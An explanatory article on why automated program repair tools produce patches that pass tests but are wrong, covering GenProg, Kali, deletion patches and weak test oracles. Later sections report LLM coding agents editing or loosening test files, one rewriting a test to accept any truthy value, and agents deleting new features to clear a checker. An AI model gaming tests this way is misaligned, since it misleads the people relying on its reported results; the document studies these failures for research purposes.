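# Recurring forms of test-passing but wrong patches in automated program repair

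## How a repair tool finds a patch, and what passing the tests shows

Automated program repair is a field of software engineering that builds tools to fix bugs without a programmer writing the fix. A typical tool takes a faulty program and its tests, then edits the source code until the program passes all of them. Interest in the field grew after 2009, when researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of New Mexico published the method behind GenProg, a tool that repairs C programs using a process modeled on biological evolution. Many newer tools are agents, built on large language models, that explore a whole code repository, edit it and run its tests.

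Using tests to decide whether a fix is right was controversial at first, as GenProg's creators recall in a retrospective (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, 2025). But it was practical, because most projects have tests and very few have a formal specification. It is now the usual practice, including for machine-learning tools. However, a test checks one result on one input, so a program can pass every test it has and still be wrong. People who read the patches these tools produce have kept finding the same few kinds of wrong patch. What a tool tries and what it checks before it stops help explain why.

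### From a failing test to a patch

GenProg is a *generate-and-validate* tool, which means it produces many candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and keeps one that passes. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) contrasts this with synthesis-based repair, where the tool works out a constraint on the new code and then constructs code that satisfies it. The difference matters less when the constraint comes from the tests, because the new code then has to be right only on those tests.

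The tool needs a program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some passing tests that represent everything the program must continue to do. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009) used one failing test and two to six passing tests for each program they repaired, which is a small number for a program such as a web server.

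A repair tool first has to guess where in the program the bug is, a step called *fault localisation*. GenProg records which statements run during each test. A statement that runs in the failing test and in no passing test gets a weight of 1. If it also runs in a passing test, it gets 0.01 (or 0, in the other setting the researchers tried). Statements that the failing test never reaches get 0, so GenProg doesn't change them. In each round, the chance of changing a statement is its weight times a general mutation rate, which was 0.06 in the setting that worked best. At that rate, a statement with a weight of 1 has a 6% chance of changing, and one with a weight of 0.01 has a 0.06% chance.

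Next come the edits. GenProg has three, and picks among them with equal probability:

- **Delete** removes the statement.
- **Insert** adds another statement after it.
- **Swap** exchanges it with another statement.

GenProg always picks the other statement at random from the same program and never writes new code. It also works only on whole statements, so it can remove or copy an entire `if` block but cannot alter an expression inside one (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012, *GenProg*). Its reuse of code rests on a guess that programmers who make a mistake in one place have probably avoided it elsewhere. For example, someone who forgot to check for a null pointer in one place probably remembered to do so in another, and the tool can copy that check. Researchers now call this the plastic surgery hypothesis.

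GenProg keeps a population of 40 variants of the program and runs for at most ten generations. In each generation it mutates variants and also crosses them, joining the first part of one to the second part of another. It then compiles every variant, runs the tests, and gives it a score called its fitness:

fitness = 1 × (passing tests that still pass) + 10 × (failing tests that now pass)

A variant that does not compile scores zero, and about a third of the variants in the 2009 experiments did not compile. Variants with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The search ends when a variant passes every test. GenProg then *minimises* the patch by removing edits that are not needed to pass all the tests.

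The score guides the search less than the comparison with evolution suggests. When only one test fails, a variant either passes it or does not, so a partial fix earns no credit. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) argue in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* that genetic search easily turns into random search here. They point to RSRepair, which searches the same kinds of edit purely at random and reportedly finds patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

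### A worked example: the greatest common divisor

Weimer and colleagues introduce the method with a short program that computes the greatest common divisor of two non-negative numbers, the largest number that divides both. The program uses the subtraction form of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until one of them reaches zero.

```c
void gcd(int a, int b) {
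    if (a == 0) {
        printf("%d", b);        // correct answer, but no stop here
    }
    while (b != 0) {
        if (a > b) a = a - b;
        else       b = b - a;   // if a is 0, b never shrinks
    }
    printf("%d", a);
    exit(0);
}
```

The bug appears when *a* is zero and *b* is not. On gcd(0,55), the program correctly prints 55 but then subtracts zero from 55 forever. The failing test requires the program to print 55 and terminate.

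Now consider this variant, which Weimer and colleagues give as an example of what a careless search could find:

```c
void gcd_2(int a, int b) {
    printf("%d", b);
    exit(0);
}
```

The patched program now passes the test it used to fail, but it no longer computes greatest common divisors. For gcd(1071,1029) it prints 1029 instead of 21, so a single test with those numbers, which the original program passes, is enough to reject the patch.

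If the passing test had been gcd(10,5) instead, `gcd_2` would have printed 5, which is correct because *b* is the greatest common divisor whenever it divides *a*. A suite of only gcd(0,55) and gcd(10,5) would therefore accept `gcd_2`.

The fitness formula does not penalize `gcd_2` heavily either. In the 2009 experiment, the original program passed five tests and failed one, so it scored 5, and a full repair would score 15. `gcd_2` scores at least 10 because it passes the test the original failed, even if it fails the other five. GenProg would not accept it as the final patch, but would be at least twice as likely to select it as a parent as to select the original.

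The search that works goes like this. Only one statement runs in gcd(0,55) and not in gcd(1071,1029): the `printf` inside the `if`. Edits therefore concentrate there. One of the statements available for copying is the `exit(0)` on the program's last line, which the failing test never reaches, stuck as it is in the loop. In the paper's example a variant inserts `exit(0)` after the `printf`, and after that a stray `a = a - b`. It passes all the tests. Minimisation removes the subtraction, which could never run anyway, and leaves a patch of one line:

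```c
    if (a == 0) {
        printf("%d", b);
        exit(0);                // the whole repair
    }
```

This is a good fix. The program now stops after printing the answer when *a* is zero, and otherwise behaves as before. But replacing the condition `a == 0` with `true` would make the repaired program behave exactly like the bad variant, `gcd_2`. The early exit is correct when *a* is zero but breaks the program for other values, so only a test with a non-zero *a* can distinguish the two versions.

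GenProg found a repair for this program in 54 of 100 trials, and a successful search took two and a half minutes on average. However, small examples make the method look better than it is. Qi and colleagues examined the patches for 11 bugs in two early GenProg papers and found correct patches for only two, both in illustrative programs of fewer than 30 lines.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

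Early papers used the word "repair" for any patch that made the program pass its tests, as Le Goues and colleagues stated explicitly in 2012, so success rates from that period may include incorrect patches. Later work calls a patch *plausible* if it gives the expected result on every test used to validate it, and *correct* if it also behaves as intended on inputs the tests do not cover. A plausible patch that is not correct is an *overfitting* patch, a term Smith and colleagues borrowed from machine learning, where a model can fit its training data closely but do badly on new data.

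Let *I* be the set of all inputs the program should handle, and let *T* be the set of inputs in the test suite. For an input *x*, let *f*(*x*) be the intended result and *P*(*x*) the patched program's result.

- The patch is plausible if *P*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) for every *t* in *T*.
- It is correct if *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *I*.
- It overfits if it is plausible and *P*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for at least one *x* outside *T*.

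Plausibility does not constrain *P* outside *T*. A branch that prints nonsense for any one untested input could be added to *P*, and every test would still pass. With 32-bit integers, gcd has about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of non-negative inputs, and its suite checked six of them.

Real patches usually do better than this arithmetic suggests, because a tool makes small edits to code that already mostly works rather than drawing at random from all the programs that fit the tests. The gcd tests tried a zero *a* only with a *b* of 55, but the one-line repair handles every *b* correctly because nothing in the code treats 55 as special. How a patch behaves outside *T* therefore depends on which edits the tool can make and which it tries first. Qi and colleagues make the related point that a test suite may serve human developers well, since they know what the program is for and want to get it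 right, and still be far too weak for an automatic search.

Plausibility is also relative to a particular test suite, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) stress in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. `gcd_2` is plausible for the suite containing only gcd(0,55), but stops being plausible once gcd(1071,1029) is added. The same thing happens with current tools. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined two commercial coding agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Between 81% and 100% of the attempts that failed the benchmark's official tests had passed the checks that the agent itself chose to run.

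Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways an overfitting patch can go wrong in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*. In incomplete fixing, some inputs that triggered the bug still give wrong results. In regression introduction, the patch breaks inputs that used to work. `gcd_2` would be a pure case of regression introduction, because it is right for every input with a zero *a* and wrong for nearly all the rest. A patch that exited early only when *a* was 0 and *b* was 55 would be a pure case of incomplete fixing, because it would break no working inputs but would not fix gcd(0,56).

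Smith and colleagues describe a wrong patch that GenProg accepted for a student's program meant to return the median of three numbers. The original program failed one of the six tests available to GenProg, which asked for the median of 2, 0 and 1. The patch made the program return the third number in most cases where the second was smaller than the first. This gives the right answer for 2, 0 and 1, and no other test in the suite had a second number smaller than its first, so the new rule was not tested on any other input. On a separate suite of seven tests that the researchers had held back, the original program failed one test and the patched program failed two. For 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returned 8 instead of 6. The patch had already been minimised, but minimisation keeps whatever edits the available tests require, so it did not remove the faulty rule. Across their whole dataset,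 Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between minimised and unminimised patches in how many held-out tests they passed.

Judging whether a patch is correct takes more than the tests, and researchers do not all use the same standard. *ComPass* (2026) counts a patch as correct if it is semantically equivalent to the developer's fix, while *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) relies on a person analysing the patch. Comparison with the developer's fix is more repeatable, but Le Goues and colleagues argue in their retrospective that it is probably too strict, because any bug has many possible fixes. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their text from the developer's fix, so matching text is clearly the wrong test. It is harder to judge whether a difference in *behaviour* is acceptable, because someone has to check what the program was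 supposed to do.

### The oracle and the harness

So far, "passing a test" has meant producing the right output. In practice, a part of the test called the *oracle* checks whether the program's behaviour was right. For gcd(1071,1029), the oracle might compare the program's output with a stored file containing 21. The *test harness* is the set of scripts and programs that run the tests and report the results to the repair tool. In the gcd example, the failing test never finishes, so the harness has to stop the program after a time limit and record a failure.

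A repair tool receives only what the test harness reports, which may not include whether the output was correct. Qi and colleagues use the term *weak proxy* for an acceptance check that tests something weaker than correct output, such as whether the program ended with exit code zero, the conventional signal for success. Under that check, `gcd_2` passes every possible test because it always ends with `exit(0)`.

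The harness also has to run code that nobody has reviewed. Weimer and colleagues recommended running variants in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and warned that a program that removes a temporary file could in theory evolve into one that deletes every file on the system. They were concerned about damage to the machine, but a variant may also have access to the files that determine whether it passes.

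Repair agents built on language models still use the old acceptance rule. In *SWE-Touch* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, an attempt succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the passing tests still do. Unlike GenProg, these agents write free-form edits and can often read the tests. A free-form edit can add a constant like 55 to a program that never contained it. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based Program Repair* that an agent with a copy of the repository can open a test file that its instructions never mention. Agents can often change test files too. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026), an agent edited test files in 26% to 68% of its runs, depending on the configuration, though writing tests was a normal part of the work in that study.

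The recurring wrong patches take four forms, all of which can be illustrated with gcd. A patch can delete the failing feature, as `gcd_2` does by dropping Euclid's algorithm. It can add a condition fitted to the failing test, such as a branch that runs only when *a* = 0 and *b* = 55. It can print nothing or exit early, which passes if the oracle checks only the exit code. Or it can interfere with the test harness or its expected-output files, for instance by deleting the file that contains the expected output, 21, when the harness treats a missing file as a match.

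## Patches that delete the failing functionality

Early repair tools mostly passed their tests by deleting a statement or a block of code, or by inserting a `return` that skipped the rest of a function. This works when only the failing test uses the faulty feature. Removing the feature prevents the fault, and the other tests still pass because they don't use it.

### The nullhttpd web server

One of the ten programs in the 2009 GenProg experiments was nullhttpd, a web server of about 5,600 lines. Web servers mostly receive two kinds of request: GET, which asks for a page, and POST, which submits data such as a filled-in form. A POST request includes the length of its data. The nullhttpd function `ReadPOSTData` used this length without checking it, so an attacker could send a negative length and write data of their choosing into the server's memory.

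Weimer and colleagues gave GenProg six passing tests, five with GET requests and one with a POST request, and it found a repair in 36 of 100 trials. The patched server no longer called `ReadPOSTData`. It processed POST data with another function that already checked that the length was above zero, so the server still handled POST requests and the attack failed. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the POST test, GenProg's patch disabled POST, and the server answered every POST request with an error page.

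Weimer told the story in the opposite order in his 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In his account, GenProg started on "Day 1" with five tests and a security hole in POST, and it produced a patch that removed POST. Adding a sixth test then led to a high-quality repair. These facts match the 2009 paper, including the number of tests, but in the paper the bad patch comes from a deliberate experiment on how much the tests matter, while in the talk it is a lesson learned early on. Both may be true, since the team could have run into the bad patch first and reproduced it later as a controlled comparison. The tone also changed. In the talk, Weimer compared program repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub as told but doesn't wash, whereas the 2009 paper calls the loss of POST "not unreasonable" as a quick fix, and safer than the common practice of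 switching a server under attack to read-only mode.

Qi's master's thesis, the longer version of the 2015 patch analysis, gives a third account. Qi and colleagues examined a nullhttpd patch from the original GenProg work and found that it had the same effect as deleting the comparison that recognises the word POST. This is the bad patch, and because of it the thesis counts nullhttpd among GenProg's failures. Qi does not say which run produced it. The verdict is fair to that patch, but not to the six-test repair that Weimer and colleagues describe.

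The POST test rejects patches that disable POST and also changes which statements GenProg is most likely to modify. Without the test, the statements that handle POST run in the failing test and in no passing test, so each gets the full weight of 1, and fault localisation cannot separate the bug from the feature that contains it. With the test, any statement that an ordinary POST request reaches drops to a weight of 0.01.

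A patch that deletes code passes the test suite if no previously passing test depends on that code and the failing test passes without it. The second condition is easy to meet when the test fails because the program does something it should not. Qi and colleagues describe several bugs in which an overly strict safety check rejected valid input. One test supplied such input and no test required the check to reject invalid input, so the tools removed the check. In three simpler bugs, in the network analyser Wireshark, a developer had left a debugging option switched on and the program printed unwanted messages.

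### Counting the deletions

Qi and colleagues could find no earlier study that had systematically checked whether GenProg's patches were correct, so they checked them. They took the published patches of GenProg, of its random-search counterpart RSRepair, and of AE, an extension of GenProg that works through all the patches that consist of a single edit. GenProg and AE had each tried the same 105 defects in large open-source C programs such as PHP and Python, and RSRepair had tried 24 of them. (Qi and colleagues keep the word "defect" for all 105, though 36 turned out to be deliberate changes to what the program does, with no bug to fix.)

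They first discarded every patch that gave a wrong result on the tool's own tests. This removed most of them, because the scripts that ran the tests often did not check the program's output. They then read each remaining patch in its context and asked whether the patched program behaved just as it would after one of two simple changes:

- deleting a single statement or block of code, or
- inserting a single `return` or `exit`.

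What the patch looked like did not matter, only what it did.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Of GenProg's plausible patches, 95% amounted to a single deletion, compared with 84% of RSRepair's and 81% of AE's. GenProg's figure is somewhat inflated because its developers ran it ten times on each defect. Its 110 patches cover only 18 defects, so an easy deletion could be counted many times. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) also counted by defect in the slides for their conference talk. All the plausible patches they analysed amounted to a deletion for 14 of GenProg's 18 defects, 8 of RSRepair's 10 and 22 of AE's 27, which is around 80% for each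 tool.

The count depends on the researchers' judgment of what the code does, and the same group was building rival repair tools at the time. But they published the patches with their analysis and had a failing test for each patch they called incorrect. The result was similar for the 11 patches from GenProg's first papers, 9 of which simply deleted functionality. Weimer and colleagues had partly acknowledged this in 2009, when they wrote that their technique "aggressively prunes functionality" unless a test covers it.

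### How a complicated edit can amount to a deletion

If nearly all the patches were deletions, it may seem odd that several years of papers did not describe them that way. One reason is that the edits did not look like deletions. Here is a simplified piece of a web server:

```c
if (is_post(request)) {
    read_post_data(request);    // the bug is in here
    send_reply(request);
}
```

GenProg could delete this block. It could also copy a `return` from elsewhere and insert it just above the block, so that the function ends before reaching it. It could replace the block with a statement that has no effect at this point, such as one that sets a variable to the value it already has. Or it could insert an assignment that makes the condition false. Only the first patch is literally a deletion, but all four stop the server from handling POST.

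Patches that combined several edits were even harder to read. For a version of the dictionary program `look`, GenProg's first successful variant differed from the original by 32 edits. Minimisation reduced the difference to 11 lines, which Weimer and colleagues described as a change to how the program handles command-line arguments. Qi and colleagues found that the patch had the same effect as removing one condition from a loop. They also interpreted other patches as deletions. The 2009 paper describes the repair for `uniq`, a program that filters out duplicate lines, as a change to how a pointer advances, but the thesis says that it removes the statement that stores each character of the input. The patched program therefore treats every file as if it were empty.

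Minimisation does not expose these cases because it never replaces a swap with a plain deletion to check whether the tests still pass. AE compared patches for equivalence to avoid testing the same change twice, but its rules were fairly shallow, such as checking for identical text or code that can never run.

GenProg edited C code after the preprocessor had expanded its macros, which made its patches longer. One of its two correct patches removes an `if` statement that supported two-digit years in Python. The developers' patch for the same change is 25 lines long, and GenProg's is 52.

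### Kali, a tool that only deletes

Having found that the tools mostly deleted code, Qi and colleagues built one that could do nothing else. Kali makes three kinds of edit:

- **Redirect a branch.** It sets the condition of an `if` to true or false, so that the same branch always runs.
- **Insert a return.** It adds a `return` before a statement. If the function has to return a pointer, Kali returns `NULL`, and if it has to return an integer, Kali tries both 0 and −1.
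- **Remove a statement**, along with everything inside it.

There is no population of variants, no crossover, no copying of code and no randomness. Kali runs the tests once to record which statements they reach, and computes three numbers for each statement *s*:

- *a*(*s*) is the number of failing tests that run *s*.
- *b*(*s*) is the number of passing tests that do not run *s*.
- *c*(*s*) measures how late *s* last runs in the failing tests, added up over those tests.

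It sorts the statements from highest to lowest by *a*, breaks ties by *b* and then by *c*, and keeps the top 500 across the whole program. If only the failing test uses a feature, that feature's statements rank first because they have the highest possible *a* and *b*.

Kali then tries all the branch edits on these statements, then all the inserted returns, then all the removals, each in order of rank. For every candidate, it runs the failing test first and moves to the next one as soon as any test fails. If all the tests pass, it accepts the patch.

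Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. For the defects where Kali found a patch, its search space held between 737 and 1,699 candidates. The older tools' search spaces seem to have held tens of thousands, even though their users had to name the source file to repair. Kali searched the whole program and usually found its patch within tens of minutes. The researchers could not write fully reliable output checks for the image library libtiff, so they inspected its results by eye and rejected 7 of 12 patches.

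In Kali's three correct patches, deletion happened to be the right change. One removes Python's support for two-digit years, which the developers had dropped on purpose, and another removes an obsolete check from PHP. The third fixes PHP code that joins two strings, where the branch for an empty first string wrongly returned nothing. Kali made the program always take the other branch, which joins the strings properly. The developers rewrote the faulty branch instead, with the same result.

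### What Kali says about the older tools

Kali works as a control because it only removes functionality. GenProg can also insert and swap code, and combine edits over many generations. If those abilities were producing good repairs, GenProg should outperform Kali, but it did not. Neither did AE, which matched Kali exactly, with plausible patches for 27 defects and correct patches for 3. Qi and colleagues concluded that the work on refining these methods had produced complex systems whose patches were no better than Kali's.

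Comparing Kali's 27 plausible patches with GenProg's 18 is not entirely fair to GenProg, because Kali ran with corrected test scripts and GenProg's patches came from runs with faulty ones. GenProg stops when a variant passes, so a faulty script could end a run with an implausible patch when a longer search might have found a plausible one. Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with corrected scripts, but they also strengthened the tests, so it is unknown whether GenProg would have found more than 18 plausible patches with the original tests and corrected scripts.

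The number of correct patches matters more, and Kali correctly patched three defects to GenProg's two. This difference is too small to show that Kali is the better tool, but it does show that copying code and evolving variants gave GenProg no visible advantage on this benchmark. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali for fixing bugs. Only one correct patch departs from the pattern of deletion. AE fixed a fault in how PHP reads web addresses by copying an existing `if` statement to a new place, which Kali could not have done.

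### Why a search finds deletions first

Deletions are easier to find, and the chance of finding one can be estimated from the settings of the 2009 version of GenProg. The mutation rate is 6% and a third of changes are deletions, so GenProg deletes a given statement that runs only in the failing test in 2% of variants. With 40 variants in a generation, the chance that at least one of them deletes it is about 55%.

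Suppose instead that the right repair is to insert one particular statement after that statement. The chance of an insertion is also 2%, but the statement to insert is picked at random, in nullhttpd's case from 1,040. The chance that any of the 40 variants makes the right insertion is then about 0.08%. This ignores crossover and selection, and sometimes several different insertions would work. Still, in this estimate the deletion is hundreds of times more likely, because it doesn't require picking a second statement.

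Patches that disable a feature are also easier to find because the edit can go almost anywhere along the path to the feature, as the four patches for the web server show, whereas a repair usually has to go in the right place. Deleting code also avoids one kind of build failure, which can occur when a patch copies a statement to a location where one of its variables does not exist.

GenProg's search space often contains no correct patch. Qi and colleagues compare GenProg with SPR, a later tool from their group that can write new conditions. SPR's search space contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contains only 3 of those patches. When a tool cannot generate a correct patch for a defect, it can only return a wrong one, such as a deletion that passes the tests, or none at all.

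Better tests should make deletions rarer, and a large study of Java programs is consistent with that. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) ran a Java version of Kali on 1,918 failed builds of open-source projects, each with exactly one test that failed or crashed. The tool found patches for only 52 builds, or under 3%, whereas the original Kali found patches for 26% of its 105 C defects. Tests can't be the only explanation, because the two samples differ in many other ways. For instance, some of the C "defects" were features that the developers had removed on purpose, so deletion was the right change. In the Java study, the tool was no more likely to find a patch for builds that crashed (2.5%) than for those that gave wrong answers (3.0%).

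Ginelli and colleagues found that missing tests were only one reason tests had accepted wrong patches. Some tests were wrong, including one that expected a vehicle's speed to be 10 when it should have been 0. The patch made that test pass by removing the line that reports two records as different, so all records counted as equal. Other tests were flaky, meaning they fail only some of the time, and the tool credited a patch when such a test passed by chance.

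The researchers also found what they call rottening tests, in which the decisive check runs only under some condition. One such test checked an item's priority only if the item had one, and crashed during that check. The patch stopped the program from recording priorities, so the test skipped the check and passed. Deleting functionality can therefore cause a test to skip the check that would have exposed the deletion, even if the test file is unchanged.

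### Deletion by language models

A language model does not pick edits at random, so the arithmetic above does not apply to it. It can write the missing code, and on ordinary bug reports current models seem to delete too little rather than too much. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects that uses the projects' tests to judge success. On 197 tasks that all five compared models solved, the models made only 65% to 72% of the deletions that the developers made. In 29% of all passing patches, the model kept the code that the developers had removed and added a condition to bypass it.

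The leftover code rarely made the tests fail. For 34 tasks in which the developers had deleted a lot of code, Ebrahimi and colleagues added a check that fails if a particular piece of the old code remains. With this check, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. The researchers note that the rejected patches are not necessarily all wrong, because a program can keep the old code and still behave correctly.

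These figures measure whether models delete what developers delete, so they would not reveal a patch that removes a feature the developers kept. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) inspected a sample of test-passing patches that had looked suspicious and found 22 incorrect ones. Half of these broke behaviour that had worked before, as deleting a feature normally would. The study estimates that 11% of all test-passing patches are incorrect, so feature deletions probably make up no more than a modest share of all such patches. By contrast, 95% of GenProg's test-passing patches amounted to a single deletion.

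Models sometimes remove code they should have left alone. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) for patches that removed unrelated code and broke working behaviour. In their own experiments, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to delete, and it still failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added code.

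The clearest evidence that agents still delete features to get rid of a defect comes from a setting without tests. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in 25 pull requests that each added a small feature. Each defect broke a project rule, such as a ban on importing web code into the part that handles data. Wynter then had an agent review each request and fix any problems it introduced, with five runs per request. Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three models, removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs, compared with 31 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 13 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

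Fable would have scored 80% if the only criterion were whether the defect was gone, but it repaired the code and kept the feature in 45% of runs.

Wynter also gave the agents reports from an automatic checker that located each defect and stated what a repair should achieve. Even with these reports, Fable removed the feature in 17 runs, Sonnet in 29 and Haiku in 19. When the checker also reported deleted files, the counts fell to 0, 2 and 7. Like the sixth test for nullhttpd, this extra check made the feature part of what the agent had to preserve, but it covered only whole files. In 21 of the Python repairs across the study, the agent kept the file and deleted the validation code inside it, which also satisfied the project's rule.

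Wynter's company sells the checker. The setting also favours deletion more than test-based repair does, because the agents could not run any tests and the features were brand new, so removing one did not break anything already in use. Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on requests with no planted defect, so it may have made some of the deletions because it rated the new code poorly, not to get past a check. The newness of the features may also explain why the results differ so much from those on SWE-bench Verified, where the faulty code is usually old and other code and tests depend on it.

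An agent that can edit the tests can instead remove the check and leave the program unchanged. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent assigned to repair failing tests, one of which required a value to equal 5. On its fourth attempt, the agent got the test to pass by rewriting it to accept any value that counts as true in JavaScript, including wrong values such as 4.

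## What deletion patches break, and when a deletion is acceptable

The harm a deletion does depends on what the deleted code was for. In 2012, Le Goues and colleagues read GenProg's repairs for 16 C programs and tested three of them on realistic traffic. They judged the repairs acceptable and reported no serious loss of functionality. Qi and colleagues disagreed. In the patches for the 105 C defects, they found deletions that opened security holes, disabled everyday features and left programs reading uninitialised memory.

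The two groups examined mostly different patches, but they disagreed about some that both examined. The 2012 paper lists the `uniq` patch, which makes `uniq` treat every file as if it were empty, among those that delete erroneous code without degrading untested functionality.

### Removed safety checks

The overly strict checks that the tools removed included one that protected libtiff against integer overflow. Computers store most whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a result that needs more bits wraps around to a much smaller number. If a program reserves memory based on such a result, it reserves too little, and an attacker may be able to write data past the end of that memory.

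According to Qi and colleagues, removing the check brought back CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability in an earlier version of libtiff that let a remote attacker run their own code. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) Similarly, in fbc, a BASIC compiler, the patches made a buffer overflow possible by removing an overly cautious check that had prevented it.

In both cases the patch is worse than the bug. A check that rejects valid input is a nuisance, but users notice it. Deleting the check makes the program accept that input, but also input designed to attack it, and nothing looks wrong until someone sends some. Test suites are also likely to miss this damage. A developer who runs into an overly strict check can turn the rejected input into a test, but someone has to think of an attack before they can write a test for it.

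### Lost features and unreliable memory

In four of the defects, a standard feature mishandled a special case. No test covered the feature's normal use, so the patches disabled or damaged the whole feature. The patched gzip, a compression program, could no longer decompress what Qi and colleagues call "non-zero files". A patched version of PHP could no longer set an element of an associative array, a table of named values, to an integer. The other two defects were in the web server lighttpd. This damage is severe, but users would probably discover it sooner than a missing security check.

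Other patches deleted code that initializes a variable. A C program then reads whatever that memory already contained. The patch passes if the leftover value happens to be harmless on the machine that runs the tests, but it may fail on another machine. Qi and colleagues give AE's patch for the fbc defect as an example.

One of the repairs that Le Goues and colleagues defended in 2012 works the same way. It addressed a different bug in lighttpd, which let an attacker overflow a buffer by sending a very long request. GenProg's patch left a variable in the size calculation uninitialized, which made the copying loop stop early on very long data. The patched server withstood the original attack and ten variants of it, nine of which had worked before, and still served ordinary pages. But the defence depended on whatever value the uninitialized variable happened to contain. Le Goues and colleagues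 describe the patch's effect as machine-specific, so their results may not hold on another machine.

Two more defects, in Wireshark and PHP, were memory-management errors. A program can crash if it releases a block of memory too early or twice. The patches removed the code that released the memory. This usually causes a memory leak, where the program keeps memory it no longer needs and fails only if it runs out. Qi and colleagues point out that the program may never run out, and that developers often work around difficult memory bugs in the same way. The leak matters little in a program that runs for a few seconds and exits, but a server that leaks memory on every request is likely to run out eventually.

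### Deletions that keep a program running

Another lighttpd defect made the server quit at startup if its configuration file contained a setting it did not recognise. The patches removed the check, so the server started anyway. Qi and colleagues count this as a possible benefit and compare it to the common practice of releasing software with assertions (internal checks that stop a program when something is wrong) switched off.

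The developers fixed the defect by adding support for the new settings. The patches did not add that support, so the patched server starts without applying the setting. This would be reasonable if the setting only changed the format of a log file, but if it restricted who could see a page, not starting would be safer.

Some tools are designed to keep programs running. ClearView, for example, patches programs during execution. It first learns conditions that hold during normal use, and its patches act only when an input violates one of them. In a test on ten security holes in the Firefox browser, ClearView closed nine, and the patched browser correctly handled all 57 ordinary web pages that the attacking team had chosen. A patch that acts only on abnormal input can leave normal behaviour unchanged, but deleting code that handles both normal and abnormal input cannot.

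### The PHP web-server study

In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that deleting functionality may be acceptable when a security hole is severe and no human operator is available. They support this with an experiment from the 2012 paper that simulated a self-repairing web server. When an intrusion detector flagged a suspicious request, the system paused the server, gave GenProg the request as a failing test, and installed the resulting patch without human approval.

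The vulnerability was in `str_replace`, a PHP function that replaces one piece of text with another. The attack used it to replace every A in a string of 65,538 As with a string of 65,535 Bs. The result should have 65,538 × 65,535 = 4,295,032,830 characters. A 32-bit number has only 4,294,967,296 possible values, so the length PHP calculated wrapped around to a number that was far too small.

GenProg's repair stopped PHP from replacing single characters, though it could still replace longer pieces of text. For example, replacing the underscore in "first_name" with a space now returned "first_name" unchanged. The researchers had written only three passing tests, which covered basic features such as splitting and joining strings.

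To measure the repair's effect on users, they replayed one day's 12,375 requests to a room-booking system at the University of Virginia. A request succeeded only if the server returned exactly the right data before the user's next request. The share of requests that the repair affected was not statistically different from zero. The retrospective also mentions 130,000 HTTP requests, but the 2012 paper used those to test repairs to nullhttpd and lighttpd, not the PHP repair.

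The result came from how the booking system used `str_replace`. It called the function in 28 places, and 11 of those calls replaced longer text and still worked. Many of the others rarely ran, or replaced underscores in labels that often had none.

A few of the single-character replacements made text safe to include in a database query. Without that step, an attacker may be able to insert their own database commands. The booking system remained safe because it also used a second function to do this. In an application that relied on `str_replace` alone, the patch would have replaced one security hole with another. Replaying ordinary requests would probably not have revealed the problem, because they don't contain attacks.

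The study therefore shows that one application could do without the feature for one day. PHP is a programming language, so the same patch would affect every other PHP program on that server. The study also found no significant effect, which does not rule out a small one. The researchers ran the machine at full load and counted late answers as failures, so normal variation in speed could have hidden a few wrong answers.

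The GenProg researchers also sent each patched program 100,000 random requests and found no new failures, though random requests are better at causing crashes than at revealing small output errors, such as an underscore that should have been a space. To see what a false alarm would do, they treated three harmless requests to nullhttpd as attacks. One of the resulting patches garbled an error response, another removed an instruction telling browsers not to store a page, and GenProg found no patch for the third request.

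A stopgap deletion should be compared with an unattended server's other options. The 2012 paper mentions several, including filtering out suspicious requests and switching to a safe mode, but its experiment did not compare them with deleting the feature. Filtering would have kept single-character replacement working for everyone else, though it might have missed a new variant of the attack. The paper also recommends a strong final check before any security patch goes live, which would matter most when nobody is there to notice a mistake.

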